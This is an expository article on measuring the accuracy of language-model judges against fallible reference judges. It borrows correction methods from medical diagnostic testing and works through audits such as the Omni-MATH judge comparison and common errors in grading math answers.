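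The design can detect a large gap between judges but cannot rank close ones. On the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek overtook GPT-OSS, with 87.3% agreement to 84.2%. On ProofBench, a separate set of 435 proofs, Gemma went from the worst of the three cheap judges to the best, and DeepSeek from the best to the worst. Grayzel ran the expensive judges only once, on the 200 proofs, so how much their verdicts vary between runs is unknown. The reference solution probably helps the cheap judges most, since it leaves them less to work out. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which judges had no reference solution and the cheap ones trailed by about 10%.

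These figures measure agreement with human graders, who can also be wrong or simply stricter. Grayzel tested this with GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges. The three cheap judges' combined verdict, which was a pass only if all three passed the proof, differed from the human grade on 121 of the 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier marks. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18, so using it as the reference would have reversed almost half the human verdicts in this sample. Its reasons often depended on one technical point, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The experiment can't show which reversals would have been correct.

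Some of those disputes also came from the marking scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed but the human grader failed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. A judge that rated such a proof mostly right had to round its mark down to 1 or up to a pass.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for the premise. It is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents refuse a task or ask a question before acting when they should. Three models judged from agents' final messages whether the agent had held back. On 277 messages that people had also labelled, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority 97.1% of the time, the open-weight model GLM-5 94.2% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 87.7%. These rates correspond to about 8, 16 and 34 disagreements, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Haiku is well beyond chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and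 GLM-5 may not be.

This comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about correctness judges. The researchers refined the grading instructions over three rounds of checking their judge's output, then gave the other two models the same prompt, which may have favoured GPT-5.4. The task also differs from grading correctness, because there is no answer key and the judge only has to recognise a refusal or a question.

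Leung and colleagues found no clear link between a judge's price and its quality. Their eight judges decided whether a cited source was relevant to a claim and whether it supported the claim. On relevance, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1, 0.908. Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about 23 times as much, scored 0.866, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.700. On support, Opus had the highest F1, 0.750, but its confidence interval overlapped with those of all the other judges.

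The two winners, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, were also the only judges that had helped produce the labels. The researchers argue that this did not determine the result, because a person settled the disputed cases. On those cases, GPT-5-mini was still the best judge of relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini, which had not helped with the labelling, was the best judge of support.

A judge's strength can depend on how the question is worded. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate explanations of why a system had denied a request, and used an exact check to determine whether following each explanation would get the request allowed. It measured each judge by AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a valid explanation above an invalid one, where 0.5 is chance. Asked whether the stated reasons were true, all three judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 and gave high marks to at least 84% of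 the explanations. Asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67. A developer who chose GPT-6 Luna as the reference and asked it the first question would have had poor labels.

The reference model has to be stronger on this task, with this prompt. General capability is a reasonable guide to that when the gap is as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Haiku, but not when the cheap judge is a good model with a reference solution to work from.

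### Scores against a reference with independent errors

Now suppose the reference is better than the judge under test but still makes mistakes, and that their errors are conditionally independent. This means the judge is equally likely to reject a correct response whether or not the reference rejected it, and the same holds for wrong responses.

As before, p is the base rate and r and s are the judge's recall and specificity. Let R and S be the recall and specificity of the reference. Both models accept a response in two situations: it is correct and both are right, or it is wrong and both are mistaken. The share of responses that both accept is therefore

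B = p·r·R + (1 − p)(1 − s)(1 − S)

The reference accepts a share A = p·R + (1 − p)(1 − S) of all responses, and the judge accepts p·r + (1 − p)(1 − s). Someone who takes the reference's verdicts as true will calculate

apparent recall = B / A

apparent precision = B / (p·r + (1 − p)(1 − s))

apparent specificity = ((1 − p)·s·S + p(1 − r)(1 − R)) / (1 − A)

The numerator for specificity is the share of responses that both judges reject. This includes wrong responses as well as correct ones that both judges mistakenly reject.

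This example has 10,000 responses with a base rate of 0.90, a judge with recall and specificity of 0.90, and a reference with 0.97 for both. The table shows the distribution of verdicts, with the truth in brackets.

| | Reference accepts | Reference rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 7,860 (7,857 correct, 3 wrong) | 340 (243 correct, 97 wrong) |
| Judge rejects | 900 (873 correct, 27 wrong) | 900 (27 correct, 873 wrong) |
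| Total | 8,760 (8,730 correct, 30 wrong) | 1,240 (270 correct, 970 wrong) |

Apparent recall is 7,860/8,760, or 0.897, almost exactly the true value. Apparent precision is 7,860/8,200, or 0.959, compared with a true value of 0.988. Apparent specificity is 900/1,240, or 0.726, compared with a true value of 0.90. The judge seems to have accepted 340 wrong answers, but 243 of them are correct answers that the reference rejected by mistake.

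Specificity suffers because wrong answers are rare. The reference misjudges 3% of each class. It rejects 270 of the 9,000 correct responses along with 970 wrong ones, so 22% of the responses it rejects are correct. It accepts only 30 wrong responses along with 8,730 correct ones, too few to make a visible difference.

If w is the share of the reference's rejections that are really correct, the formula for specificity simplifies to

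apparent specificity = s − w(r + s − 1)

With w = 0.218, this is 0.90 − 0.218 × 0.80 = 0.726. The rule for recall is the same, except that r replaces the first s, and w becomes the share of the reference's acceptances that are really wrong. If the judge does better than chance, independent errors in the reference can only lower the judge's measured recall and specificity.

Under this formula, a perfect judge would have an apparent specificity of only 0.78 in this example. If the tested judge's true recall rose from 0.90 to 1.00 and its true specificity stayed the same, its apparent specificity would fall from 0.73 to 0.70, because it would accept more of the correct answers that the reference had rejected.

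Balanced accuracy is more reliable for ranking judges. If every judge's errors are independent of the reference's, Youden's J (recall + specificity − 1) shrinks by the same factor for every judge tested on the same responses against the same reference. In the example the factor is 0.78, so a true J of 0.80 appears as 0.62. The judge with the highest true balanced accuracy therefore also has the highest measured balanced accuracy, apart from sampling error.

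F1 changes little at a high base rate, from 0.942 to 0.927, because it leaves out true negatives. At other base rates the damage moves:

| Base rate | Apparent recall (true 0.90) | Apparent specificity (true 0.90) | Apparent precision (true) | Apparent F1 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.897 | 0.726 | 0.959 (0.988) | 0.927 (0.942) |
| 50% | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.876 (0.900) | 0.876 (0.900) |
| 10% | 0.726 | 0.897 | 0.500 (0.500) | 0.592 (0.643) |

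When only 10% of responses are correct, measured recall drops sharply. Measured precision happens to be accurate in this case, because the judge accepts equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and the reference's mistakes on them cancel.

A reference with a recall and specificity of 0.97 is better than many real ones. In Grayzel's sample, Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of about 0.93 and a specificity of 0.83 when measured against human judgments. GPT-OSS-120B had a recall of 0.91 against human judgments, but its apparent recall would have been 0.66 if Opus had been the reference and the two models had erred independently.

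For the judge in the main example, apparent specificity stays within 0.05 of the true value only if the reference wrongly rejects no more than about 7 in 1,000 correct responses. To establish with 95% confidence that the reference meets this limit, people would have to check more than 400 correct responses and find no false rejections. An audit of 100 responses that finds one or two mistakes is far too small.

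### Corrections from medical testing

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades, because they often can compare a new test only with an older, fallible one. Gart and Buck (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, gave a probabilistic model for such comparisons. Disease in their model corresponds to a correct answer here, sensitivity to recall, and prevalence to the base rate of correct answers.

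The error can be large in practice. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* examined five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on 623 patient samples. Bacterial culture, the usual reference, misses some infections but almost never reports one that isn't there. Treating culture as the truth made all the newer tests look worse than they were, because any infection they found that culture had missed counted as a false positive.

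If the reference's own recall and specificity are known, simple algebra can recover the judge's. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two such methods and found that the one by Staquet and colleagues, which is equivalent to Gart and Buck's, works well when errors are independent. For specificity, it amounts to

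corrected specificity = (R × judge's rejections − judge's rejections that the reference accepts) / (R × all responses − reference's acceptances)

With the counts above, this gives (0.97 × 1,800 − 900) / (0.97 × 10,000 − 8,760) = 846/940 = 0.90, which is the true value.

One of their medical examples compared a cell sample test for precancerous lesions with a reference biopsy that had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91. The correction raised the test's sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89. The other method, by Brenner, lowered it to 0.50, so a doctor's opinion of the test would depend heavily on which formula the researchers used.

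Even the better method is unreliable when one class is rare. If the developer in the main example assumed a recall of 0.98 instead of 0.97 for the reference, the corrected specificity would be 0.83, and assuming 0.96 would make it 0.99. In the simulations, estimates could also fall below 0 or rise above 1 when prevalence was under 10% or over 90%. Correcting a benchmark score, rather than a judge's recall and specificity, raises similar problems.

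*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* covers tests in which experts must interpret both the new result and the reference result. It estimates how unreliable their readings are from how well the experts agree with each other, measured by kappa. Without a correction for this unreliability, sensitivity and specificity come out too low, by amounts that depend on kappa and prevalence. For a language model judge, the equivalent would be to measure how often the reference model gives different grades when it grades the same response twice. This would catch random errors, but not mistakes that the reference model makes every time.

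### What shared errors do to the scores

The reference's mistakes can also make the judge look better than it is when the judge makes the same ones. If both models reject a correct answer, the comparison records a true negative, and if both accept a wrong answer, it records a true positive.

Let d be the share of responses that both models accept beyond what independence would predict. The share that both reject also rises by d, because each model still accepts the same number of responses. Apparent recall then rises by d/A and apparent specificity by d/(1 − A), where A is again the share that the reference accepts. The measure computed on the smaller group therefore rises more, just as it fell more before.

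The table reuses the main example and varies how strongly the two models' errors correlate within the correct responses and within the wrong ones.

| Error correlation | Apparent recall | Apparent specificity | Apparent precision | Apparent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.897 | 0.726 | 0.959 | 0.927 |
| 0.07 | 0.901 | 0.755 | 0.963 | 0.931 |
| 0.21 | 0.910 | 0.812 | 0.972 | 0.940 |
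| 0.42 | 0.922 | 0.899 | 0.985 | 0.952 |
| 0.53 (judge repeats every reference error) | 0.928 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.959 |
| True values | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.942 |

At a correlation of 0.42, apparent specificity is almost equal to its true value, but only because two biases cancel. Recall and F1 are already too high. When the judge repeats every mistake that the reference makes, all four measures are too high. We cannot tell which row applies from the two models' verdicts alone.

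If the judge is identical to the reference, every verdict matches and F1 is 1, even if the verdicts are wrong. For example, a judge that accepts every answer would get an F1 of 1 against a reference that also accepts every answer.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* has a worked example of the same effect. In it, 20% of patients are infected, and the reference test detects only half of the infections but gives no false positives. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results correlate at 0.4 among infected patients, the measured sensitivity is 96%, because both tests detect the same easy cases.

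Shared errors also make the corrections unreliable. In the main example, the formula for corrected specificity gives 0.94 instead of 0.90 when the error correlation is 0.07, and an impossible 1.01 when it is 0.21. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also found that both methods failed when the two tests' errors were clearly related. For such cases they recommend latent class models, which estimate the error rates of several tests together without treating any of them as the truth. These models also need to account for dependence between tests. The one that worked best in the campylobacter study allowed for dependence among the three tests based on the same technology.

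### Evidence that judges share errors

Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often give them the same grading prompt and answer key, so the models are likely to make some of the same errors. The best measurements of these shared errors come from tasks other than checking answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied preference judgments between two responses. Their main panel consisted of five small open-weight models with two prompts each, which makes ten judges. Across 1,133 pairs of responses, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. They convert this into an effective number of judges with a standard formula from survey statistics:

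n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For ten judges this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. It describes how much averaging over the panel reduces random variation, and it does not mean that three or four of the judges would vote as accurately as all ten.

More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. This means that when one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies did not reduce the correlation, which was about as high as between pairs of Gemini models.

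The best evidence for this method's independence premise is the correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a frontier judge and those of a small open-weight one. Their unequal accuracy does not fully explain the low value, because with error rates of about 11% and 34% the correlation could have reached 0.49. However, the small judges in this study were models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which were right only about two-thirds of the time. A current cheap judge that performs almost as well as a frontier model may share errors with it, as frontier models do with each other.

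*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found items that every model in a panel got wrong. It tested 32 models, including several of the strongest from late 2026, on three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. All 32 models contradicted that label on 38 items in one task, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If the models erred independently, the expected number of such items would be far below one.

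A stronger model from the panel would have been useless as a reference on those items. But the clustering does not prove that the models share a particular flaw, because some items are harder than others. People disagree about many of the harder items, so the most common human label is not always clearly right. Two of the tasks had three possible labels, so two models could both differ from the most common human label and still disagree with each other.

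*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to comparing a cheap judge with a stronger one. It tested Jev, a cheaper decision model, and several language models on grading against rubrics. On all seven test sets with ordered grades, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. The study also examined 84 cases in which Jev was confident and, according to the label, wrong. Three language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96% to 97% of their verdicts on these cases, so a developer who used one of them as the reference would have missed nearly all of these errors. Some of the 84 may be mistakes in the labels, since looking for confident disagreements with a label is also a good way to find bad labels.

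The AgentAbstain results point the same way, though less clearly. If GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 erred independently at the rates measured against human labels, they would agree on about 92% of messages, but they agreed on 96% to 97% of a larger sample. Haiku and GPT-5.4 would be expected to agree on 86%, but they agreed on 92% to 95%. Shared errors can't explain all of the extra agreement. Even if Haiku had repeated every one of GPT-5.4's mistakes, the two could have agreed on at most 91% of the human-labelled messages, so the larger sample was probably easier.

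Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can add as a reference. In AgentAbstain, a majority vote of the three judges agreed with people 94.6% of the time, less often than GPT-5.4 alone. Grayzel's majority vote of three cheap judges agreed with people on 86.3% of the 1,000 proofs, compared with 87.3% for its best member. Requiring all three to pass a proof raised agreement to 87.9%, which is within the margin of error. This stricter rule passed fewer wrong proofs but rejected more correct ones, raising precision from 0.744 to 0.855 and lowering recall from 0.912 to 0.777. Over four runs on the sample of 200, its agreement with people varied by about 1 point, while that of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek varied by more than 2.

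None of these studies measures how often a cheap correctness judge and its stronger reference make the same mistake when both have the same answer key. A developer can measure this with a modest number of human labels by sampling the reference's rejections more heavily. In the main example, a random 100 of the 10,000 responses would include only about 12 that the reference rejects, and two or three of those rejections would be mistakes. Labeling 100 of the reference's rejections instead would turn up about 22 mistakes, enough to estimate the share of its rejections that are wrong to within about 8 points. People also need to label some of the responses that the reference accepts, including some that the judge accepts too, because a wrong answer that both models accept produces no disagreement. Weighting each sample by the size of the group it came from then gives estimates of the judge's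 true recall and specificity, without assuming that the two models err independently.

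## Settling disagreements between two judges

Comparing a judge with a stronger one produces a list of responses on which the two give different verdicts. The disagreement rate is the length of that list as a share of all responses. If every response is either correct or incorrect and each judge must pick one, exactly one of the two judges is wrong in each disagreement. With error rates e₁ and e₂, and a share b of responses on which both judges are wrong, the disagreement rate is

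D = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

Suppose D is 8%. One judge may be perfect and the other wrong on 8% of responses, or each may be wrong on a different 4%. Or one may be wrong on 20% and the other on 12%, if the second is wrong only where the first is too. D alone doesn't show which of these cases holds or which judge is better.

People can find out which judge is better by grading the disputed responses themselves. This gives the difference between the judges' error rates, e₁ − e₂, because the shared mistakes b cancel. But the individual error rates stay unknown because b is unknown.

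### Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini

In *Omni-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) published 4,428 olympiad-level problems and Omni-Judge, an open model that grades answers to them cheaply. They trained it on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts. Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o just over 91% of the time and with people 86% of the time, while GPT-4o agreed with people 98% of the time. These figures probably come from different samples, because Omni-Judge disagreed with people on 14% of responses. If all the figures came from the same responses, that could be at most 11%, the sum of its 9% disagreement with GPT-4o and GPT-4o's 2% disagreement with people.

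When Gao and colleagues released the benchmark, the best model they tested solved about 61% of the problems. By January 2026, the leading models were solving 80% to 90%. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues asked whether Omni-Judge could still distinguish between these models in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026). First, a mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for a judge that only compares final answers. The revised set, *Omni-MATH-2* (2026), keeps all the problems but offers the 4,181 untagged ones as a separate subset. Five models answered the problems in this subset, and Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini each graded all the answers against the answer key.

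| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 |

Under Omni-Judge, Kimi K2 Thinking comes first and Gemini 3 Pro is level with GPT-5. Under GPT-5 mini, Gemini leads by three points.

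The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8% of the total. Ballon and colleagues drew 100 of these disagreements at random, and two mathematicians decided which judge was wrong in each case and why.

| Reason for the mistake | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged whether two answers were equivalent | 75 | 1 |
| Followed its instructions too literally or not closely enough | 10 | 1 |
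| Error in the dataset | 5 | 9 |
| Extracted the wrong final answer | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 |
| Cases in which the judge was wrong | 86 | 12 |

The reasons for Omni-Judge's errors add up to 92, so some cases presumably had more than one. The dataset was at fault in 14 of the 100 cases, 11 with a wrong or incomplete reference answer and three with an ambiguous problem. Among the remaining cases, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 and GPT-5 mini in three, which gives the published figure of 96.4%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 99%.

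Most of the dataset errors counted against GPT-5 mini, because it followed the reference answers as instructed, and those answers were wrong. Excluding these errors is fair when measuring how well a judge compares an answer with its reference, but they should be included when measuring how often the final verdict is mathematically correct. Including them lowers Omni-Judge's share of the mistakes to 88%.

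The verdicts on GPT-5 also show that a benchmark score is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. The two judges' scores for GPT-5 differ by only one point, or about 44 answers, but the judges disagree on 338 answers. GPT-5 mini alone must have accepted about 191 of these, and Omni-Judge alone about 147. If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge was right in at most about 50 of the 338 disagreements, so it wrongly accepted at least about 100 answers. These false acceptances offset most of its false rejections in the score. The same may have happened with Kimi K2 Thinking, for which the two judges' scores are nearly identical.

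Ballon and colleagues found that the judges differ more on harder problems. They divided the problems into four tiers of difficulty and, for each tier, subtracted the score GPT-5 mini gave each model from the score Omni-Judge gave it. From the easiest tier to the hardest, the gap grew from −3.3 points to −12.0 for Gemini, from −3.1 to −9.7 for DeepSeek and from −2.5 to −6.7 for Claude. The gap changed sign for the other two models, going from −2.3 to +2.3 for GPT-5 and from −1.5 to +3.9 for Kimi. On the hardest problems, then, Omni-Judge was more lenient than GPT-5 mini towards these two models and stricter towards the other three. Because disagreements in opposite directions cancel, these gaps are a lower limit on how often the judges disagreed. By subject, calculus had the largest gaps, up to 11.7 points for DeepSeek.

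The audit's main conclusion is weakened because the mathematicians checked disagreements only on GPT-5's answers, while the change in ranking comes from Gemini's. Omni-Judge probably made the same kinds of mistakes on Gemini's answers, but nobody has checked why it was so much stricter with Gemini than with GPT-5. Length may be one cause, because Ballon and colleagues ran Omni-Judge with a limit of 4,096 tokens for the prompt and response together, and a model that writes longer solutions would exceed it more often.

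### An equivalence that takes work to see

Some of the equivalences that Omni-Judge missed were simple. It rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the key had 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number. Others would slow down a human grader. One problem, from a Chinese team selection test, takes the numbers from 1 to n in any order, a₁ to aₙ, and asks for the smallest possible value of the sum of min(aᵢ, 2i − 1). The reference answer leaves the result as a sum:

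Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), for i from 1 to n

GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. To show that the two are equal, let k = ⌈(n + 2)/3⌉. Since 2i − 1 rises with i and n + 1 − i falls, the smaller term is 2i − 1 before k and n + 1 − i from k onwards. The first k − 1 odd numbers add up to (k − 1)², and the remaining terms add up to (n − k + 1)(n − k + 2)/2. For n = 4, k is 2 and the total is 1 + 6 = 7, which is 20/3 rounded up. In general, the total is n(n + 1)/3 when that is a whole number and (n(n + 1) + 1)/3 otherwise, which matches GPT-5's answer.

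Omni-Judge rejected the answer because only one of the two expressions contained a ceiling function. GPT-5 mini found the reference sum in the response's intermediate steps and checked the algebra from there to the final answer. The two mathematicians confirmed that the two expressions are equivalent, with help from a panel of five models. GPT-5 was on that panel, so it helped check its own answer, but in this case anyone can redo the algebra.

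### Problems on which both judges fail

Studying only the disagreements between two judges can miss faults in the dataset. Of the 247 tagged problems, 61 came with an image in the original competition, and the dataset had lost many of these images. GPT-5 replied to 28 of the 61 that it lacked the information to answer and asked for the figure. Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies incorrect and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect, so the judges disagreed on only one of them.

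Another 54 problems ask for an estimate, which the competition graded by how close it was to the true value. One asks how many whole numbers up to a million can be written as a product a·b with b between a and 4a/3. GPT-5 answered 143,498, and the true count is 130,348. That answer earns 18.44 out of 25 points under the competition's formula, but Omni-Judge marked it incorrect. The two judges agreed on 88% of the estimation problems, and both often rejected estimates that would have scored well.

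Whether these count as judge errors depends on what the judges were asked to do. Both were instructed to compare the answer with a key, and by that standard 143,498 does not match 130,348. The mistake was sending the problem to a judge that works this way. But the benchmark score is still wrong, and neither judge flagged the problem. On the full tagged set, across all five models, the judges disagreed 176 times. Omni-Judge was wrong in 64.8% of those cases and GPT-5 mini in 6.8%, and the rest were too ambiguous to settle or had no reference answer.

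Ballon and colleagues recommend using several judges on contested items, allowing verdicts other than correct and incorrect, and reading the data. The first recommendation would not have helped with the items with missing images, because almost none of them were contested.

### The debate over discrepant analysis

Ballon and colleagues used their audit to compare two judges. An audit could also be used to correct the disputed labels and then calculate recall and specificity from the corrected table. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis, and they argued about it in the 1990s, when new DNA tests for chlamydia began to find infections that the older method, growing the bacteria in culture, had missed. Laboratories retested the patients on whom the two methods disagreed, changed the label where the retest supported the DNA test, and recalculated recall and specificity.

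Hadgu (1996) objected in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the resulting sensitivity and specificity are too high, even if the retest is perfect. This happens because retesting can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that even a coin flip in place of the retest would raise the apparent agreement.

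The guidance has an example with 220 patients, of whom 51 have the disease. A new test and an older one disagree on nine patients, and a perfect retest supports the new test on eight of them. The two tests agree on the other 211, but both are wrong on seven of these, missing six cases of the disease and giving one false positive. The middle column below is calculated from the guidance's revised table.

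| | Older test taken as the truth | After settling disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

Settling the disagreements made the specificity estimate more accurate and the sensitivity estimate less accurate, because the six infections that both tests missed now count as true negatives.

Settling only the disagreements shows which test makes fewer errors and how many fewer, but not the ratio between their error counts. The FDA's conclusion that it shows which test is right more often, but not by how much, is therefore slightly too strict. On the nine disputed patients, the older test made eight errors and the new test made one. The difference of seven is the same across all patients, where the older test made 15 errors and the new test made eight. But the older test made eight times as many errors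 as the new one on the disputed patients, and less than twice as many overall.

Discrepant analysis also had defenders, at least for some purposes. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* compared its bias with that of using culture alone as the reference. For specificity, the bias of discrepant analysis was small and generally less than with culture. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

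The main example from the previous section shows when each side's argument applies to judges. In that example, 90% of 10,000 responses are correct, the judge's recall and specificity are both 0.90, and the reference's are both 0.97. Suppose people now settle every disagreement correctly and leave the labels unchanged where the judge and reference agree.

| Error correlation | Recall before | Recall after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
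|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.726 | 0.905 |
| 0.21 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.812 | 0.922 |
| 0.53 (judge repeats every reference error) | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| True values | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

If the two judges' errors are independent, settling the disagreements removes nearly all of the bias, and even at a correlation of 0.21 it improves specificity considerably. Settling them changes nothing if the judge repeats all of the reference's mistakes, because the reference is then right in all 700 disagreements, even though 300 of its verdicts are wrong. A lopsided result like the 96.4% for Omni-Judge is therefore good evidence about which judge is better, but weak evidence that the better judge is accurate.

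### Checking a sample of agreements

The remedy is to have people grade some of the agreements as well as the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, found that researchers generally advise against discrepant analysis and that several have proposed this change. The review adds that the change may not remove the bias when the retest is itself imperfect. The FDA considers adjusted estimates possible if the retest is trustworthy and the agreements are sampled at random.

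The weighting from the previous section then uses four groups: both judges accept, only the first accepts, only the second accepts, and both reject. If N is the size of a group and c is the share of a random sample from it that people find correct, then for the first judge

recall = (sum of N·c over the two groups it accepts) / (sum of N·c over all four groups)

specificity = (sum of N·(1 − c) over the two groups it rejects) / (sum of N·(1 − c) over all four groups)

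The published scores imply that the two judges agreed on about 3,843 of GPT-5's answers (92%), with both accepting about 3,343 and both rejecting about 500. Ballon and colleagues did not grade these answers. The table shows how much shared errors among them could matter. It assumes that Omni-Judge was wrong in 88% of the disagreements in each direction. The rates of shared error in the second row are invented for illustration.

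| | GPT-5 mini, recall | GPT-5 mini, specificity | Omni-Judge, recall | Omni-Judge, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agreement is right | 0.995 | 0.965 | 0.952 | 0.802 |
| Both are wrong on 1% of joint acceptances and 10% of joint rejections | 0.981 | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.744 |

GPT-5 mini is the better judge in both rows. But the share of wrong answers it accepts is 3.5% in one row and 8.9% in the other, and we can't tell from the audit which figure is closer to the truth.

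The sample of agreements can be small. If people graded 300 random agreements and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that both judges were wrong on at most about 1% of all agreements, or 38 answers. GPT-5 mini made about 41 mistakes in the disagreements (12% of 338), so even with a clean sample, it could have made nearly twice as many mistakes as the audit found. The sample should include more than a proportional share of the 500 joint rejections, because a wrong reference answer usually leads both judges to reject a correct response.

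### A benchmark that reviewed the agreements

In Leung and colleagues' test of judges that check citations, a human reviewed the 870 decisions on which the six labelling models agreed as well as the 378 on which they split. The test used a long report on 25 topics. The researchers introduced errors into about 60% of its claims and extracted 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source, each with one label for relevance and one for support.

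This design can in principle catch mistakes that the models share, but the reviewer started from the models' decisions, and approving a unanimous verdict is easier than overturning it. A stronger check would be for someone to label a sample of the unanimous cases without seeing the verdicts.

Relevance accounted for 263 of the splits and support for 115. Many of the relevance splits arose because the relevance prompt also covered whether the source provided supporting information. For example, one edited claim describes the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions in calculus, as a finite sum, and cites a textbook that correctly calls it infinite. The source is relevant but contradicts the claim, so a judge following this prompt could reasonably fail it on both relevance and support. Reviewers must decide what the relevance question means before they can use cases like this to tell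 which model is better.

A single model dissented in 44% of the splits, and the six were evenly divided in only 12%. On the relevance splits, the models in the panel matched the reviewer between 38% and 85% of the time. These rates exclude the decisions on which all six models agreed. If the unanimous labels are correct, the model with the lowest rate was right on about 74% of all the relevance decisions, and the model with the highest was right on about 94%.

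Rankings of the eight judges under test also changed when Leung and colleagues looked only at the split cases:

| Judge | Relevance F1, all cases | Relevance F1, split cases | Support F1, all cases | Support F1, split cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.832 | 0.710 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.420 | 0.726 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | – | 0.671 | 0.780 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | – | 0.750 | 0.672 |

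Leung and colleagues take this as evidence that scores on the full set don't predict scores on the ambiguous cases well. That is plausible for relevance, where every judge did worse on the splits. For support, three of the eight judges did better on the splits, even though these were meant to be harder, possibly because the base rate is different. Only 18.4% of the claims in the full set have a source that supports them. If the share is higher among the splits, F1 would rise even if a judge's error rates stayed the same.

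The benchmark also shows that judges can agree without being especially accurate. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 93.6% of decisions, more than any other pair, yet they had the two lowest F1 scores on support (though the margins of error for all eight judges overlap). All eight judges were too strict about relevance, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of the sources, compared with 79.3% under the final labels. Comparing any two of them would have shown which was stricter, but not that both were too strict.

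## Errors in judging mathematical answers

Most of Omni-Judge's mistakes in the audit came from failing to identify two expressions as equal. This fault makes a judge reject correct answers, while other faults make it accept wrong ones. Rule-based checkers and language models are prone to different kinds of faults.

### Types of error

The table gives a small example of each common error. A false rejection lowers recall and a false acceptance lowers precision.

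| Type of error | Reference answer | Response | The judge's mistake | Lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed equivalence (unsimplified fraction) | 2/3 | 4/6 | Rejects it because the strings differ | Recall |
| Missed equivalence (different closed form) | C(n, 4) | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | Does not expand the binomial coefficient | Recall |
| Wrong extraction | 14 | "The answer is 14, since x = 7" | Reads 7 as the final answer | Recall |
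| Wrong extraction | 14 | "2x = 14, so the answer is 7" | Reads 14 as the final answer | Precision |
| Missing unit | 6.79 N·m | 6.79, when the question asks for newton-metres | Insists on the unit | Recall |
| Wrong unit | 3 hours | 3 minutes | Compares only the numbers | Precision |
| Incomplete solution set | x = 2 or x = −2 | x = 2 | Accepts a partial match | Precision |
| Too much tidying | AaCCRr (a genotype) | AaCCrr | Ignores capital letters | Precision |
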